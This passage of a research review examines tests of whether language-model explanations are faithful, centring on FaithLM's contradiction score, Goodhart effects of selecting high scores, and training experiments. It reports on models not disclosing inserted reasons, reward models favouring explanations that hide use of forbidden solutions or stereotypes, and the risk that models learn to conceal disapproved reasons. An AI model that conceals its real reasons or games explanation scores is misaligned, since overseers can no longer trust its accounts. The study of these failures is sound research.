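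Asking a model why its answer changed may not settle the matter, as the last two columns of the table suggest. Hao and colleagues asked the models why they had not mentioned the missing item, and counted a reply as disclosure if it gave the inserted rationale as the model's own reason. Overall, the models failed to disclose the extreme thoughts in more than 90 percent of cases. They usually gave another explanation, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. There were as many follow-up questions as runs with an inserted thought (30,000), so some questions apparently concerned lists that did contain the item.

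### What else the added sentence changes

The first premise, that a contrary statement changes only the point at issue, is false because any added sentence also lengthens the prompt, draws attention to a topic and may mention one of the possible answers. The word-insertion test showed that even a single word can change an answer. In an example from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), adding "increasingly" to a question about spending money without paying it back changed a model's answer from "debt" to "bankruptcy".

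Even text that agrees with a model can change its answer. Xie and colleagues showed models the background information they had given to support their answers, then asked the questions again. Between 2 and 17 percent of the PopQA answers changed, including 12 percent of Vicuna-7B's, though a change in the task's format may explain some of this. Irrelevant text can have much larger effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a paragraph about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question. The share of answers that followed the false statement rose from 29 to 93 percent in Pythia-2.8B, an older model, but fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B.

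Measuring how much of a change is due to a sentence's content requires control sentences. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used them in a test that is nearly the reverse of FaithLM's. A model read short profiles of four or six candidates, chose one in answer to a question, and named a candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing information. For example, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a false sentence stating that the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film.

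For each question there were five conditions:

- **R0:** ask again with nothing changed.
- **R1:** add the missing fact to the profile of the rejected candidate.
- **R2:** add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to that profile.
- **R3:** add the missing fact to the profile of a third candidate, which the model had not mentioned.
- **R4:** add the irrelevant sentence to the third candidate's profile.

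R0 checks that the choice is stable, and the choice never changed in 1,264 trials. Comparing R1 with R2, or R3 with R4, isolates the effect of the sentence's content. Comparing R2 with R4 isolates the effect of its placement. The outcome is whether the model now chooses the candidate whose profile was edited, and a comparison is informative when one edit leads the model to choose that candidate and the other does not.

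| Comparison | Only the first edit worked | Only the second edit worked | Odds ratio | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the rejected candidate (R1, R2; four options) | 25 | 7 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Missing fact or irrelevant sentence, at the third candidate (R3, R4; four options) | 17 | 6 | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| Irrelevant sentence at the rejected or the third candidate (R2, R4; six options) | 36 | 9 | 4.00 | 0.0008 |

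The first row offers some evidence that stated reasons matter. Across three models, the missing fact changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence in the same place, and this held when Rastogi left out any one of the models. But the experiment was designed around the comparison in the second row, which was not significant after correction for the study's twelve comparisons. That comparison did remain significant with six options, where the counts were 22 and 5, but the result depended on a single model. With a second group of three models, neither content effect was significant after correction, although that part of the study may have been too small to detect one.

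The clearest result was that adding an irrelevant sentence to the rejected candidate's profile got that candidate chosen more often than adding the same sentence to the third candidate's profile got the third candidate chosen. This may be because the rejected candidate was usually the runner-up, with about twice the third candidate's initial probability, so a small disturbance could put it ahead, but the evidence for this is weak. A second measure, the probability the model gave to each option, complicates the result because it moved in the opposite direction.

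The missing-fact sentences were also more fluent than the irrelevant ones. In the one-third of cases where fluency was most similar, the odds ratio fell from 3.57 to 2.00 and was no longer statistically significant. Rastogi concludes that "whether the model's stated reason caused the original decision is still unknown".

In the defender's favor, these disturbances were small. In the third row, the irrelevant sentence alone decided the choice in 36 of about 550 cases. Clumsy placement could hardly explain FaithLM's much higher flip rates, but contrary statements that give away another answer, as in the ECQA case about electricity, might explain more of the flips. FaithLM's experiments had no irrelevant sentences for comparison, so they can't show how much of the score comes from the content of the contradiction.

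The result also depends on the type of intervention. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied explanations that highlight the most important fifth of the words in a text. They kept the highlighted words and either deleted the rest or replaced it with text from other examples. They checked how often the highlighted words preserved the model's prediction better than the same number of random words. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the highlighted words did better 86.4 percent of the time with deletion but only 42.6 percent of the time with replacement, which is worse than chance.

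This gap of 44 percentage points was the largest. The median gap on short texts was only 1.7 points, so the two interventions usually agreed. The study tested models of at most 8 billion parameters and used highlighted words rather than contrary statements, so its numbers don't apply to FaithLM. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both interventions and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence. The explanation the search found for the loan would fail this check, because adding a contradiction favours income while deletion favours the postcode.

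### Negation

Many contrary statements contain the word "not", which language models handle unreliably. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted a negative word into questions that models had answered correctly, producing questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Any city except Madrid would be a correct answer. The eight models still repeated their original answer in 37 to 71 percent of cases, and more often when they had been confident of it. The rate was 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.

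Yoon and colleagues also found that, inside four of the open models, the negative word weakened the components that retrieve the original answer and strengthened others that promote alternatives of the same kind, often a particular one such as Paris. The models did not seem to work out what "not" excludes and then choose from what was left. If the original answer was not suppressed enough, the model repeated it.

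In these tests the "not" was in the question, whereas FaithLM puts it in an added statement. If models treat the two similarly, negation could distort the score in either direction. A confident model might keep its answer even though it relied on the point the statement denies. Or the "not" might weaken an answer mentioned nearby and promote a favoured alternative, so that the answer changes for reasons that have little to do with the explanation.

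Fouilhé and colleagues tested the effect of negating a statement, although only in the older Pythia models. They compared prompts that began "The capital of Poland is London" with prompts that began "The capital of Poland is not London". In the largest model, adding "not" reduced how often the model answered with the word named in the prompt, such as "London", by 42 percentage points. In the smallest model, a statement and its denial had nearly the same effect.

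A careful writer can often avoid the problem by stating the opposite without a "not", as the FaithLM preprint does when it changes "push each other away" to "pull each other closer". But some claims, such as "Paperclips contain steel", have no such opposite. The natural ways to contradict that claim are to insert a "not" or to make a rival claim, such as that paperclips are plastic, which introduces a new fact.

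### When a real reason scores low

The search discards explanations that score low, so it also assumes that contradicting a real reason will change the answer. This assumption fails whenever another reason is enough to keep the answer the same.

Suppose, in a variation on the invented loan example, that the model relies on both the postcode and a long record of repaying debts, and that either would be enough for approval. Contradicting one reason leaves the other in place, so the probability of approval stays near 0.90 even if the model treats the contradiction as certain. An explanation that cites either reason is therefore correct but scores close to zero. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, and their standard example is a victim who receives two fatal shots at once.

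A related pattern is *preemption*, in which one cause prevents another from acting. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses Alice because she is a woman and so never checks her poor credit. If she had been a man, the lender would have checked her credit and refused her anyway. If her credit had been good, it would still have refused her for being a woman. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, even though her gender was the actual cause. The formal solution is to hold part of the process as it actually was. If we hold fixed that no credit check failed, changing Alice's gender changes the outcome. An experimenter who can only add sentences to a prompt cannot hold a step inside the model fixed.

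Overdetermination can arise in very simple systems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes one with two internal parts, A and B, which each copy an input X that is either 0 or 1. The output Y is 1 if either part is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

If an experimenter switches off either A or B alone, the output still equals X, so an explanation that mentions only A passes this test, as does one that mentions only B. To discover that both matter, the experimenter has to set one part directly and watch the output. If A is the whole explanation, setting A to 0 should always give an output of 0. But the output is still 1 whenever X is 1, because B carries the signal.

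This kind of redundancy is probably common in neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that a layer contains many neurons acting at once, some of which are likely to have similar effects. Tests that disable one component at a time will systematically miss redundant causes, and only a test of every combination is guaranteed to find them all. Ten candidate reasons would have 1,023 combinations.

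The defender's best reply is that an explanation can mention several reasons. If the explainer wrote that the model relied on both the postcode and the repayment record, a statement denying both could turn the approval into a refusal. But the explainer would first have to think of this pair, and couldn't infer it from the list of earlier attempts, because each reason scored close to zero by itself. An explanation that cited the postcode and a stable income would also score well, because of the income.

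Whether the model used a consideration and whether contradicting it changes the answer are therefore separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Contradicting it changes the answer | Contradicting it does not change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used it** | "Magnets attract steel", for a model that chose the paperclip on that basis and believes the contradiction | The postcode, or either of two reasons that are each sufficient |
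| **The model did not use it** | The applicant's stable income | The day of the week on which the application arrived |

An overseer wants to know which row an explanation belongs in, while the contradiction score shows only the column.

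## What selecting the highest score favours

In the loan example, the contradiction score was wrong about two explanations, the postcode and the stable income. A search adds another problem, because it tries many explanations and picks one because it scored well. An explanation can score well because it is right or because its contradiction is persuasive, so choosing a high score selects for both.

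This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How much harm it does depends on how the measure and what it stands for vary, as a simple model can illustrate.

### The winner of a search

Suppose that an explanation's contradiction score is the sum of two parts:

S = R + P

R is the part of the change in the model's answer that occurs because the contrary statement undermines a reason the model actually used. P is the part that occurs because the statement is persuasive, whether or not the model had used the point it denies. The explanation that cited a stable income scored 0.70, and nearly all of that was P.

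Now suppose that the explainer writes n explanations independently, and that R and P are normally distributed and unrelated to each other. We can measure both from their averages, so that a typical explanation has R = 0 and P = 0. The expected R of the highest scorer then follows in three steps:

1. The variances of R and P add up to the variance of S, and sd(S), the standard deviation of S, is the square root of this sum.
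2. The highest of the n scores is on average m × sd(S) above the mean, where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution.
3. On average, R accounts for a share var(R) / var(S) of any score's distance from the mean.

Multiplying the last two gives

expected R of the winner = m × var(R) / sd(S)

and the same formula with var(P) in place of var(R) gives the winner's expected P.

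FaithLM allows up to 20 attempts, and for n = 20, m is about 1.87. Suppose, for illustration, that R has a standard deviation of 1 and P a standard deviation of 2. Then sd(S) is the square root of 5, or about 2.24, and the winner has an expected R of about 0.84 and an expected P of about 3.3.

| Explanations tried | Expected R of the winner | Expected P of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
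| 5 | 0.52 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 4.49 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 5.80 |

The search does find better explanations in this model, since R rises with the number of attempts. But choosing by R directly would reach 1.87 with 20 attempts. The score also rises five times as much as R does, so anyone who reads the whole increase as faithfulness will badly overestimate what the search achieved. Scoring one explanation per question avoids this bias because its P is as likely to be below average as above, so the errors tend to cancel out over many questions. They don't cancel out when the highest score is selected, because the winner's P is nearly always above average.

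### When selection helps and when it hurts

The result changes with the assumptions. If R and P are correlated, the formula becomes m × (var(R) + cov(R, P)) / sd(S), where cov(R, P) is their covariance. With 20 attempts, this gives:

| Standard deviations of R and P | Correlation | Expected R of the winner | Expected P of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
| 2 and 1 | 0 | 3.34 | 0.84 |
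| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 3.53 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.8 | −0.84 | 3.34 |

Selection works well when R varies more than P, as it would if the explainer's guesses ranged from right to wrong while their contradictions were about equally persuasive. The average persuasive force doesn't matter unless it is so high that the target model follows every contradiction. In that case all the explanations get the top score, and the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

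A positive correlation also helps. It is plausible for ordinary factual questions, where denying the fact that led a competent model to its answer would often overturn that answer. The magnet question is an example if the model relied on the attraction between magnets and steel.

In the last row, the highest-scoring explanation is a worse guide to the model's reasons than one picked at random. This happens when it is hard to contradict the real reasons persuasively but easy to contradict the unused ones, as with the postcode and the stable income. It is most likely when a model relies on a bias or a habit. Siegel and colleagues (2025) describe a related danger in training, where a model rewarded for both faithfulness scores and human approval could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would disapprove of its real reasons.

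An experimenter could reduce the variation in P by asking the target model for 20 explanations, without showing it any scores, and choosing only among those. None of these would be an attempt to raise the score, so extreme values of P should be rarer. In the fourth row of the table, where P's standard deviation is 0.5, the highest-scoring explanation has most of the R that was available. But the model may never give the right explanation without being prompted. Eftekharizadeh's models credited the supposed expert so rarely that 20 explanations from one of them would often include none that did.

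The model also assumes that extreme values of P are no more common than a normal distribution implies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the discrepancy between a measure and a goal is normally distributed. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values, so a higher score there indicates a worse result. A few exceptionally forceful contrary statements, such as those that give away another answer, could have a similar effect. A contradiction score can't follow a power law, because a probability can't fall by more than 1. With this ceiling, many explanations may tie for the top score, and the search then has no way to choose the most faithful of them.

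Finally, R is not quite the same as faithfulness, since an explanation that cites one of two sufficient reasons is faithful but has a low R.

### Learning from scores and stopping early

FaithLM's explainer reads its earlier attempts and their scores, so its explanations are not independent draws. If it keeps rephrasing one idea, 20 attempts offer less choice than 20 independent ones would. If it learns from the scores, its later attempts will score higher on average, and the search may find a higher score than the best of 20 independent draws would. But much of what it learns may be how to persuade. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and no correlation, R accounts on average for only 0.2 of each point by which one explanation outscores another.

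How much the explainer can learn depends on what the score measures. If the score is 1 when the answer flips and 0 otherwise, every explanation on the list has scored 0, because the search ends at the first 1. The explainer can see which explanations failed but has no successful one to imitate. A score based on probabilities would also show which ones came closest to flipping the answer.

Chuang and colleagues limit the optimization pressure by stopping at the first flip instead of looking for the largest change. On MedMCQA, a single request for an explanation led to a flip about 70 percent of the time, so many searches probably ended at the first attempt. In the model above, if the search stopped at the first explanation that scored at least one standard deviation above average, it would take about six attempts on average, and the chosen explanation would have an expected R of 0.68 and an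 expected P of 2.7. Both are lower than for the best of 20 by the same proportion, so persuasive force still accounts for four-fifths of the increase in the score.

Stopping at a flip also puts more pressure on some questions than on others. A question goes through all 20 steps only if no contradiction changes the answer. One possible cause is that the search has already rejected the right explanation, as it did with the postcode.

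Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an answer will flip by chance. If the target model changed its answer at random in 5 percent of trials, there would be a 64 percent chance of at least one flip in 20 attempts, regardless of the explanations. Retesting the returned explanation would catch most of these accidents, but not an explanation whose contradiction is reliably persuasive.

FaithLM's other loop, which searches for a better trigger prompt, is less exposed to chance because it averages scores over a sample of questions. But a prompt that regularly elicits claims with persuasive contradictions still has an advantage after averaging. A good average can also hide bad individual explanations. In *Optimizing Explanations*, Raedler, Tadesse and colleagues optimized explanations that assign importance to input features, and compared several measures of robustness while holding faithfulness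 constant. When a measure graded the explanations as a set, the optimizer could produce inconsistent and unintuitive explanations for individual inputs, even when the set achieved the desired trade-off.

### Earlier searches over highlighted words

Researchers ran into these problems earlier, with explanations that highlight words in the input. Two common scores for such explanations are *comprehensiveness*, how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and *sufficiency*, how well the highlighted words alone preserve that confidence.

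In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched directly for the highest-scoring highlights, typically allowing 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Their simplest method tried random highlights and kept the best, much like the independent draws in the calculation above. On sufficiency, it beat LIME, a popular method for estimating which words matter, in 9 of 10 comparisons. Selection can therefore raise a score a great deal even when the candidates are random.

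Some of these high scores seem to have arisen because the test inputs were unusual. A text with most of its words missing is unlike ordinary training data, so a model's response to it may depend on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Hase and colleagues therefore trained a second group of models on the original texts plus copies with random words removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average, but it made high explanation scores harder to find. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the comprehensiveness achieved by random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. On SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, it fell only from 87.4 to 84.6.

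Hase and colleagues think it is easier on unfamiliar inputs to find a set of words that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. The second group of models may also have learned to rely on more words at once, which would lower the scores for a different reason. Hase and colleagues still argue that researchers should be comfortable optimizing these scores once a model has been trained on inputs with missing words, and they recommend their best search method for doing so.

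That remedy would do little for FaithLM, because its contrary statements are ordinary sentences, which are already familiar to a language model. The model's tendency to follow a new claim about income comes from training, so making the test inputs more familiar would not remove it.

A score can rise even when the explanations barely change. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) put a wrapper around a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The wrapper detected whether the input was a complete review, only the highlighted words, or a review without them. It passed complete reviews to the model, but if the highlighted words were missing, it set the confidence in the original label to zero. The comprehensiveness score of one method's highlights rose from 0.18 to 0.89, with almost no change in the predictions or explanations.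 The score for random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method scored without the wrapper.

FaithLM doesn't change the target model, so it can't raise its scores this way. The experiment still gives a reason to be careful when comparing scores between models, because a difference may reflect how the models handle the test inputs rather than how good the explanations are.

### Explanations that encode the answer

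An explainer can also score well by using the explanation to pass on the answer. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one network selects part of an input and a second network predicts the label from that selection. When the two networks were trained together on images of handwritten digits, one system identified the digit from a single pixel with 96.0 percent accuracy. The first network was classifying the digit itself and encoding the result in the position of the pixel it selected. Given the same pixels, EVAL-X, an independent evaluator trained on random selections of pixels, was 11.4 percent accurate, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

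They also proposed REAL-X, a method that trains the second network on random selections so that the two networks can't develop a code. REAL-X's selections used more pixels, and EVAL-X was 86.7 percent accurate on them.

FaithLM's target model does not train with the explainer, so the two can't develop a private code either. But a written explanation can give the answer in plain words, as the one about coins and purses did.

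An independent evaluator such as EVAL-X makes encoding harder, but Hsia and colleagues found ways around it. In one, they took the model's label for a film review and highlighted the words in the review that were most characteristic of that label in the training data. With ten highlighted words, EVAL-X was 83.7 percent accurate, while the model itself was 92.5 percent accurate on complete reviews. Hsia and colleagues counted only a drop of more than 10 percent as a sign of encoding, so these explanations passed. The highlights were reasonable evidence for the label, since a review that contains "awful" is probably negative, but Hsia and colleagues chose them without checking which words the model had used.

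Someone with direct access to EVAL-X could try words from the review until one produced the desired label. A single word chosen this way would be enough to match the model's accuracy. FaithLM does something quite similar, trying out text on a fixed model until the output changes in the desired way.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, partly defend EVAL-X. They define an explanation as encoding if the choice of what to show carries information about the label beyond what the shown content provides. In their example, an explanation of a diagnosis highlights the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither feature is evidence about pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

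Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score does not encode. But a limit on an explanation's size can make that score unattainable, and the highest-scoring explanation within the limit may then encode. They found this with REAL-X in a test where the colour of one part of an image determined which of two animal pictures supplied the label. When REAL-X could select only one part of the image, it always selected the relevant picture and left out the colour that made it relevant.

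Puli and colleagues subtract a penalty for the information that the choice itself reveals. If the penalty is large enough and the estimates are accurate, an encoding explanation scores below a non-encoding one. This is like estimating P and subtracting it from S. They leave the extension to written explanations for future work, so their method does not yet correct the contradiction score.

Encoding can occur without any search. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3 short reviews, including one that called the writer's day resplendent and the movie hollow. A second sentence was either a simple ending or an instruction to swap the adjectives. The model had to judge the sentiment about the movie and select all the words it had relied on. In more than 70 percent of cases, it selected the adjective that applied to the movie but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Such an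 explanation could also earn a high contradiction score, because a statement that the movie was not hollow might well change the model's answer. FaithLM would then stop searching without having found the omitted sentence.

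## What happened when explanations were trained on such scores

FaithLM searches for one explanation at a time and leaves both models' weights unchanged. Researchers can also train a model on such a score, so that whatever earned a high score on one question affects how the model explains its other answers. Four experiments from 2025 and 2026 did something like this, though none used the contradiction score. One rewarded explanations for convincing the model, and another rewarded reasoning for changing the model's decision. The third used a judge that saw only the text, and the fourth rewarded explanations for mentioning what had changed the answer.

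### Explanations that convince the model

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, studied models that classify hotel or product reviews as truthful or deceptive. They argue that a faithful explanation can't support both an answer and its opposite. In their example, GPT-4 cites the same positive language in a review to explain both why the review is truthful and why it is deceptive.

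Their measure is called PEX, for prediction-explanation consistency:

PEX = log(odds after reading the explanation) − log(odds before reading it)

The odds are the probability the model gives its own answer divided by the probability it gives the opposite answer. Suppose a model gives "deceptive" a probability of 0.80, which is odds of 4 to 1. If reading its explanation raises this to 0.95, or 19 to 1, PEX is log(19/4), or about 1.56. If the probability instead falls to 0.50, PEX is about −1.39. A negative score means the model gave its answer a lower probability after reading the explanation.

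PEX applies the *weight of evidence*, which *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes as a measure of how strongly evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, it also equals the log of how many times more likely the model is to write the explanation when defending its answer than when defending the opposite one. This second form looks like a good test of faithfulness because it would catch an explanation that the model would offer for either answer. But a language model's probabilities need not obey Bayes' rule from one prompt to another, so the two forms can give different results. Zhao and Daumé used the first form because the probability of a long text is harder to estimate and depends on its length. They therefore measured how far an explanation moves the model toward its own answer, which is a kind of influence. FaithLM measures how far the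 contrary statement moves the model away from its answer.

Zhao and Daumé tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-13B and Yi-1.5-9B. PEX was below zero for 85.6 percent of Mistral's explanations, 75.4 percent of Llama's and 61.7 percent of Yi's. They conclude that these explanations are inconsistent and therefore unfaithful.

That may be too harsh, because Zhao and Daumé had first trained the models to judge a review directly, and any text placed between the review and the answer might make such a model less confident. For Mistral on hotel reviews, even the highest-scoring explanation sampled for each review scored −2.1 on average. Replacing the explanation with an irrelevant paragraph would have shown how much of the drop came from the explanations' content.

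Some of the low scores do seem deserved. Mistral explained one "truthful" verdict partly by noting that the reviewer recommends another hotel, "a practical and often truthful element". This wording is almost identical to part of a sample explanation by GPT-4 that Zhao and Daumé had put in the prompt. Mistral apparently copied the reason from there, and its explanation scored −2.7.

To raise the scores, Zhao and Daumé used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. They sampled 80 explanations for each review and ranked them by PEX. For hotel reviews, they paired explanations from the top tenth with ones from the bottom tenth, and for product reviews they used the top and bottom twentieths. After training, Mistral's explanation of the same verdict scored 2.0. It cited the reviewer's evident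 annoyance and details about the room and services.

Zhao and Daumé then checked faithfulness with a form of simulatability. They trained a "student" model on 10 or 20 reviews, each with the answer and explanation given by the original model, the "teacher". The student judged new reviews without explanations, and its F1 score, out of 100, measured how well its answers matched the teacher's.

| Teacher and reviews | Average PEX before training | Average PEX after training | Student F1, answers only | Student F1, untrained explanations | Student F1, trained explanations |
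|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, hotels | −5.6 | −0.5 | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Llama-2, hotels | −3.9 | 2.7 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Yi-1.5, hotels | 1.3 | 5.1 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, products | −6.5 | −3.7 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Llama-2, products | −4.4 | −1.8 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Yi-1.5, products | −1.7 | 0.1 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

PEX rose in all six cases, although in three of them the trained explanations still made the model less confident on average. In all six cases, students trained on the new explanations also scored higher than students trained on the earlier ones, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. This improvement is the best evidence that optimizing for influence can make explanations more faithful. The student never saw an explanation of the review it was judging, so the explanations couldn't help by giving away the answer. They had to contain something that carried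 over to other reviews, and text that merely pushed the model toward its answer would be unlikely to contain that.

The test doesn't rule out that the explanations simply taught the task. The teachers' F1 scores against the true labels were about 93 or 94, so a student that gets better at spotting fake reviews will also agree with its teacher more often. An explanation could produce this improvement by teaching the student that fake reviews tend to lack detail, even if the teacher relies on something else, such as punctuation. The teacher's mistakes would be more informative, because a student should repeat them if it had learned the teacher's reasons but not if it had only learned to spot fakes.

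The largest gain was also the least certain. With 10 training reviews, the Yi students on product reviews scored 68.0 with untrained explanations and 81.9 with trained ones, but the 95 percent intervals were plus or minus 11.8 and 8.1. PEX rose least in this case, so the size of its increase is not a good guide to how much the explanations improved. Each student also started from the same pretrained model as its teacher, so an observer built on a different model might benefit less.

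Faithfulness may still have risen somewhat, because a model that has learned to detect fake reviews is probably influenced by the same kinds of evidence in an explanation as it uses in a review.

### Rewarding dependence on reasoning

A second experiment rewarded the influence of the reasoning a model writes before it decides. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each moment whether to speak. Speaking is right at only about 13 percent of moments, for instance when the group has accepted a factual error. The main model was Qwen3-8B, which can decide with or without writing out its reasoning.

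They trained it by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several responses to each prompt and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was

r = 1[correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first factor is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise. The term dep is 1 if cutting the reasoning off partway would have changed the decision and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore gets a reward of 1.3 if it depends on the rest of the reasoning and 1 if it doesn't, while a wrong decision gets 0.

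Cutting off the reasoning does more than remove its content, although it looks like a sensible way to reward causal faithfulness. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 percent when it reasoned normally. The disruption itself might push the model back toward speaking, regardless of what the missing text contained.

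Mendi and Bent tested this with neutral filler. Cutting the original model's reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 percent of its decisions, while replacing the reasoning with filler of the same length changed 40.3 percent. Much of the effect of a cut could therefore come from disturbing the format. The 12.6-percentage-point difference estimates how much the content of the first half mattered, since keeping it preserved decisions that the filler did not.

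Training did not increase this difference, which was 12.6 points for the original model. It was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs with the bonus for dependence, and 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points in three runs that rewarded only correct decisions. The results varied less with the bonus. Training didn't clearly improve decisions either.

Mendi and Bent suggest that a model can earn the bonus by learning to depend on having reasoning text present, without depending more on its content. Removing the text could then change the model's output even if reading it would not help explain that output.

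The reward is also odd in that its bonus goes to reasoning that would have led to a mistake if it had stopped early. There are only two possible decisions, so if the final one is correct and a cut would have changed it, the decision at the cut must have been wrong. The bonus was probably easiest to earn when silence was correct, because nearly all the changes from disrupted reasoning were toward speaking.

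The training may also have had little effect. With this method, the model learns only when responses to the same prompt earn different rewards, and in the original setup all the responses earned the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups. Mendi and Bent later reduced this to about 3 in 16, and the quality of the decisions plateaued at the same level. Weak training is therefore a less likely explanation for the plateau, but this result doesn't show how a stronger signal would have affected the model's dependence on its reasoning.

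The reasoning became somewhat more plausible. The model named the correct kind of contribution, such as a factual correction or a definition, in 37.8 percent of cases before training, 42.5 percent after training for accuracy and 47.4 percent after training with the bonus. These categories were hard to apply, and two people who labelled the same 120 pieces of reasoning agreed on only 38.3 percent of them. Even a reliable increase would show only that the model more often gave a correct reason for speaking, not necessarily the one that led it to speak.

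### A judge that sees only the text

PEX depends on whether an explanation convinces the model that wrote it. In ordinary training, an explanation must often convince a *reward model* instead, which scores responses roughly as a human judge would. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) points out that a reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it can't check whether an explanation matches how the model being trained reached its answer.

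They tested this in two settings, each with a cue that the model was not supposed to use:

- **Algebra problems.** The prompt contained a "math book" that included the solution, along with an instruction not to use the solutions.
- **Pronouns.** The model chose "his" or "her", for example, in a sentence that mentioned someone's profession, and the prompt told it not to rely on stereotypes.

In both settings, the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. It could therefore use the cue, give an answer that the reward model scored highly, and leave the cue out of the reasoning.

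The reward models favoured responses that didn't mention using the solutions. For 200 algebra problems, Ferreira and colleagues had another model write correct responses that either admitted using the solutions or left this out. When the prompt prohibited using the solutions, the larger of two reward models gave lower scores to the responses that admitted it. Without the prohibition, both kinds of response scored highly. Penalizing an admitted violation is reasonable in itself, but it made breaking the rule without saying so more attractive.

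Selection alone could produce misleading explanations. When Ferreira and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and kept the one that the larger reward model scored highest, the share of stereotyped pronouns rose from 56.7 to 72.4 percent. When a neutral word replaced the profession, the share was only 51.5 percent, so the rise came mostly from the profession. The share of responses that acknowledged a stereotype rose only from 23.3 to 30.3 percent.

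The algebra results are harder to interpret because most of the increase in accuracy was due to the reward model's ability to pick out correct answers, which makes it hard to tell whether hidden copying also increased. When the solution was in the book, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 93.6 percent while acknowledgments fell from 2.7 to 1.7 percent. Selection raised accuracy by a similar amount when the solution was missing, from 56.4 to 78.6 percent, so the advantage from having the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

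Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model by DPO, using each reward model to choose the preferred response from ten samples. To give the reward model evidence of what had driven an answer, they then asked each question again without the cue and, if the answer changed, added a disclaimer to the original response before the reward model scored it. In the algebra setting, the disclaimer read "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In a stricter version, they added it only if the original answer was the one the cue favoured and the new answer was not.

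The next table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations. Ferreira and colleagues counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue favoured, gave a different answer without the cue, and did not acknowledge using the cue. "Majority" means they used the most common result among 16 samples.

| Training | Algebra, single answer | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single answer | Pronouns, majority |
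|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Larger reward model, text only | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Larger, disclaimer for any change | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Larger, stricter disclaimer | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| Smaller reward model, text only | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| Smaller, disclaimer for any change | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Smaller, stricter disclaimer | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |

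Training on the text alone made unfaithful explanations more common in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions were in the pronoun setting with the smaller reward model, so the damage depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly. Adding the disclaimers helped a lot with pronouns but had little effect on algebra, where many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

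The causal information seemed to be responsible for the improvement. In a separate check, Ferreira and colleagues added the disclaimer to each of 16 responses and then selected the best one, which was largely ineffective. With the stricter disclaimer, selection removed 71 percent of the cue's effect in the pronoun setting and 41 percent in the algebra setting.

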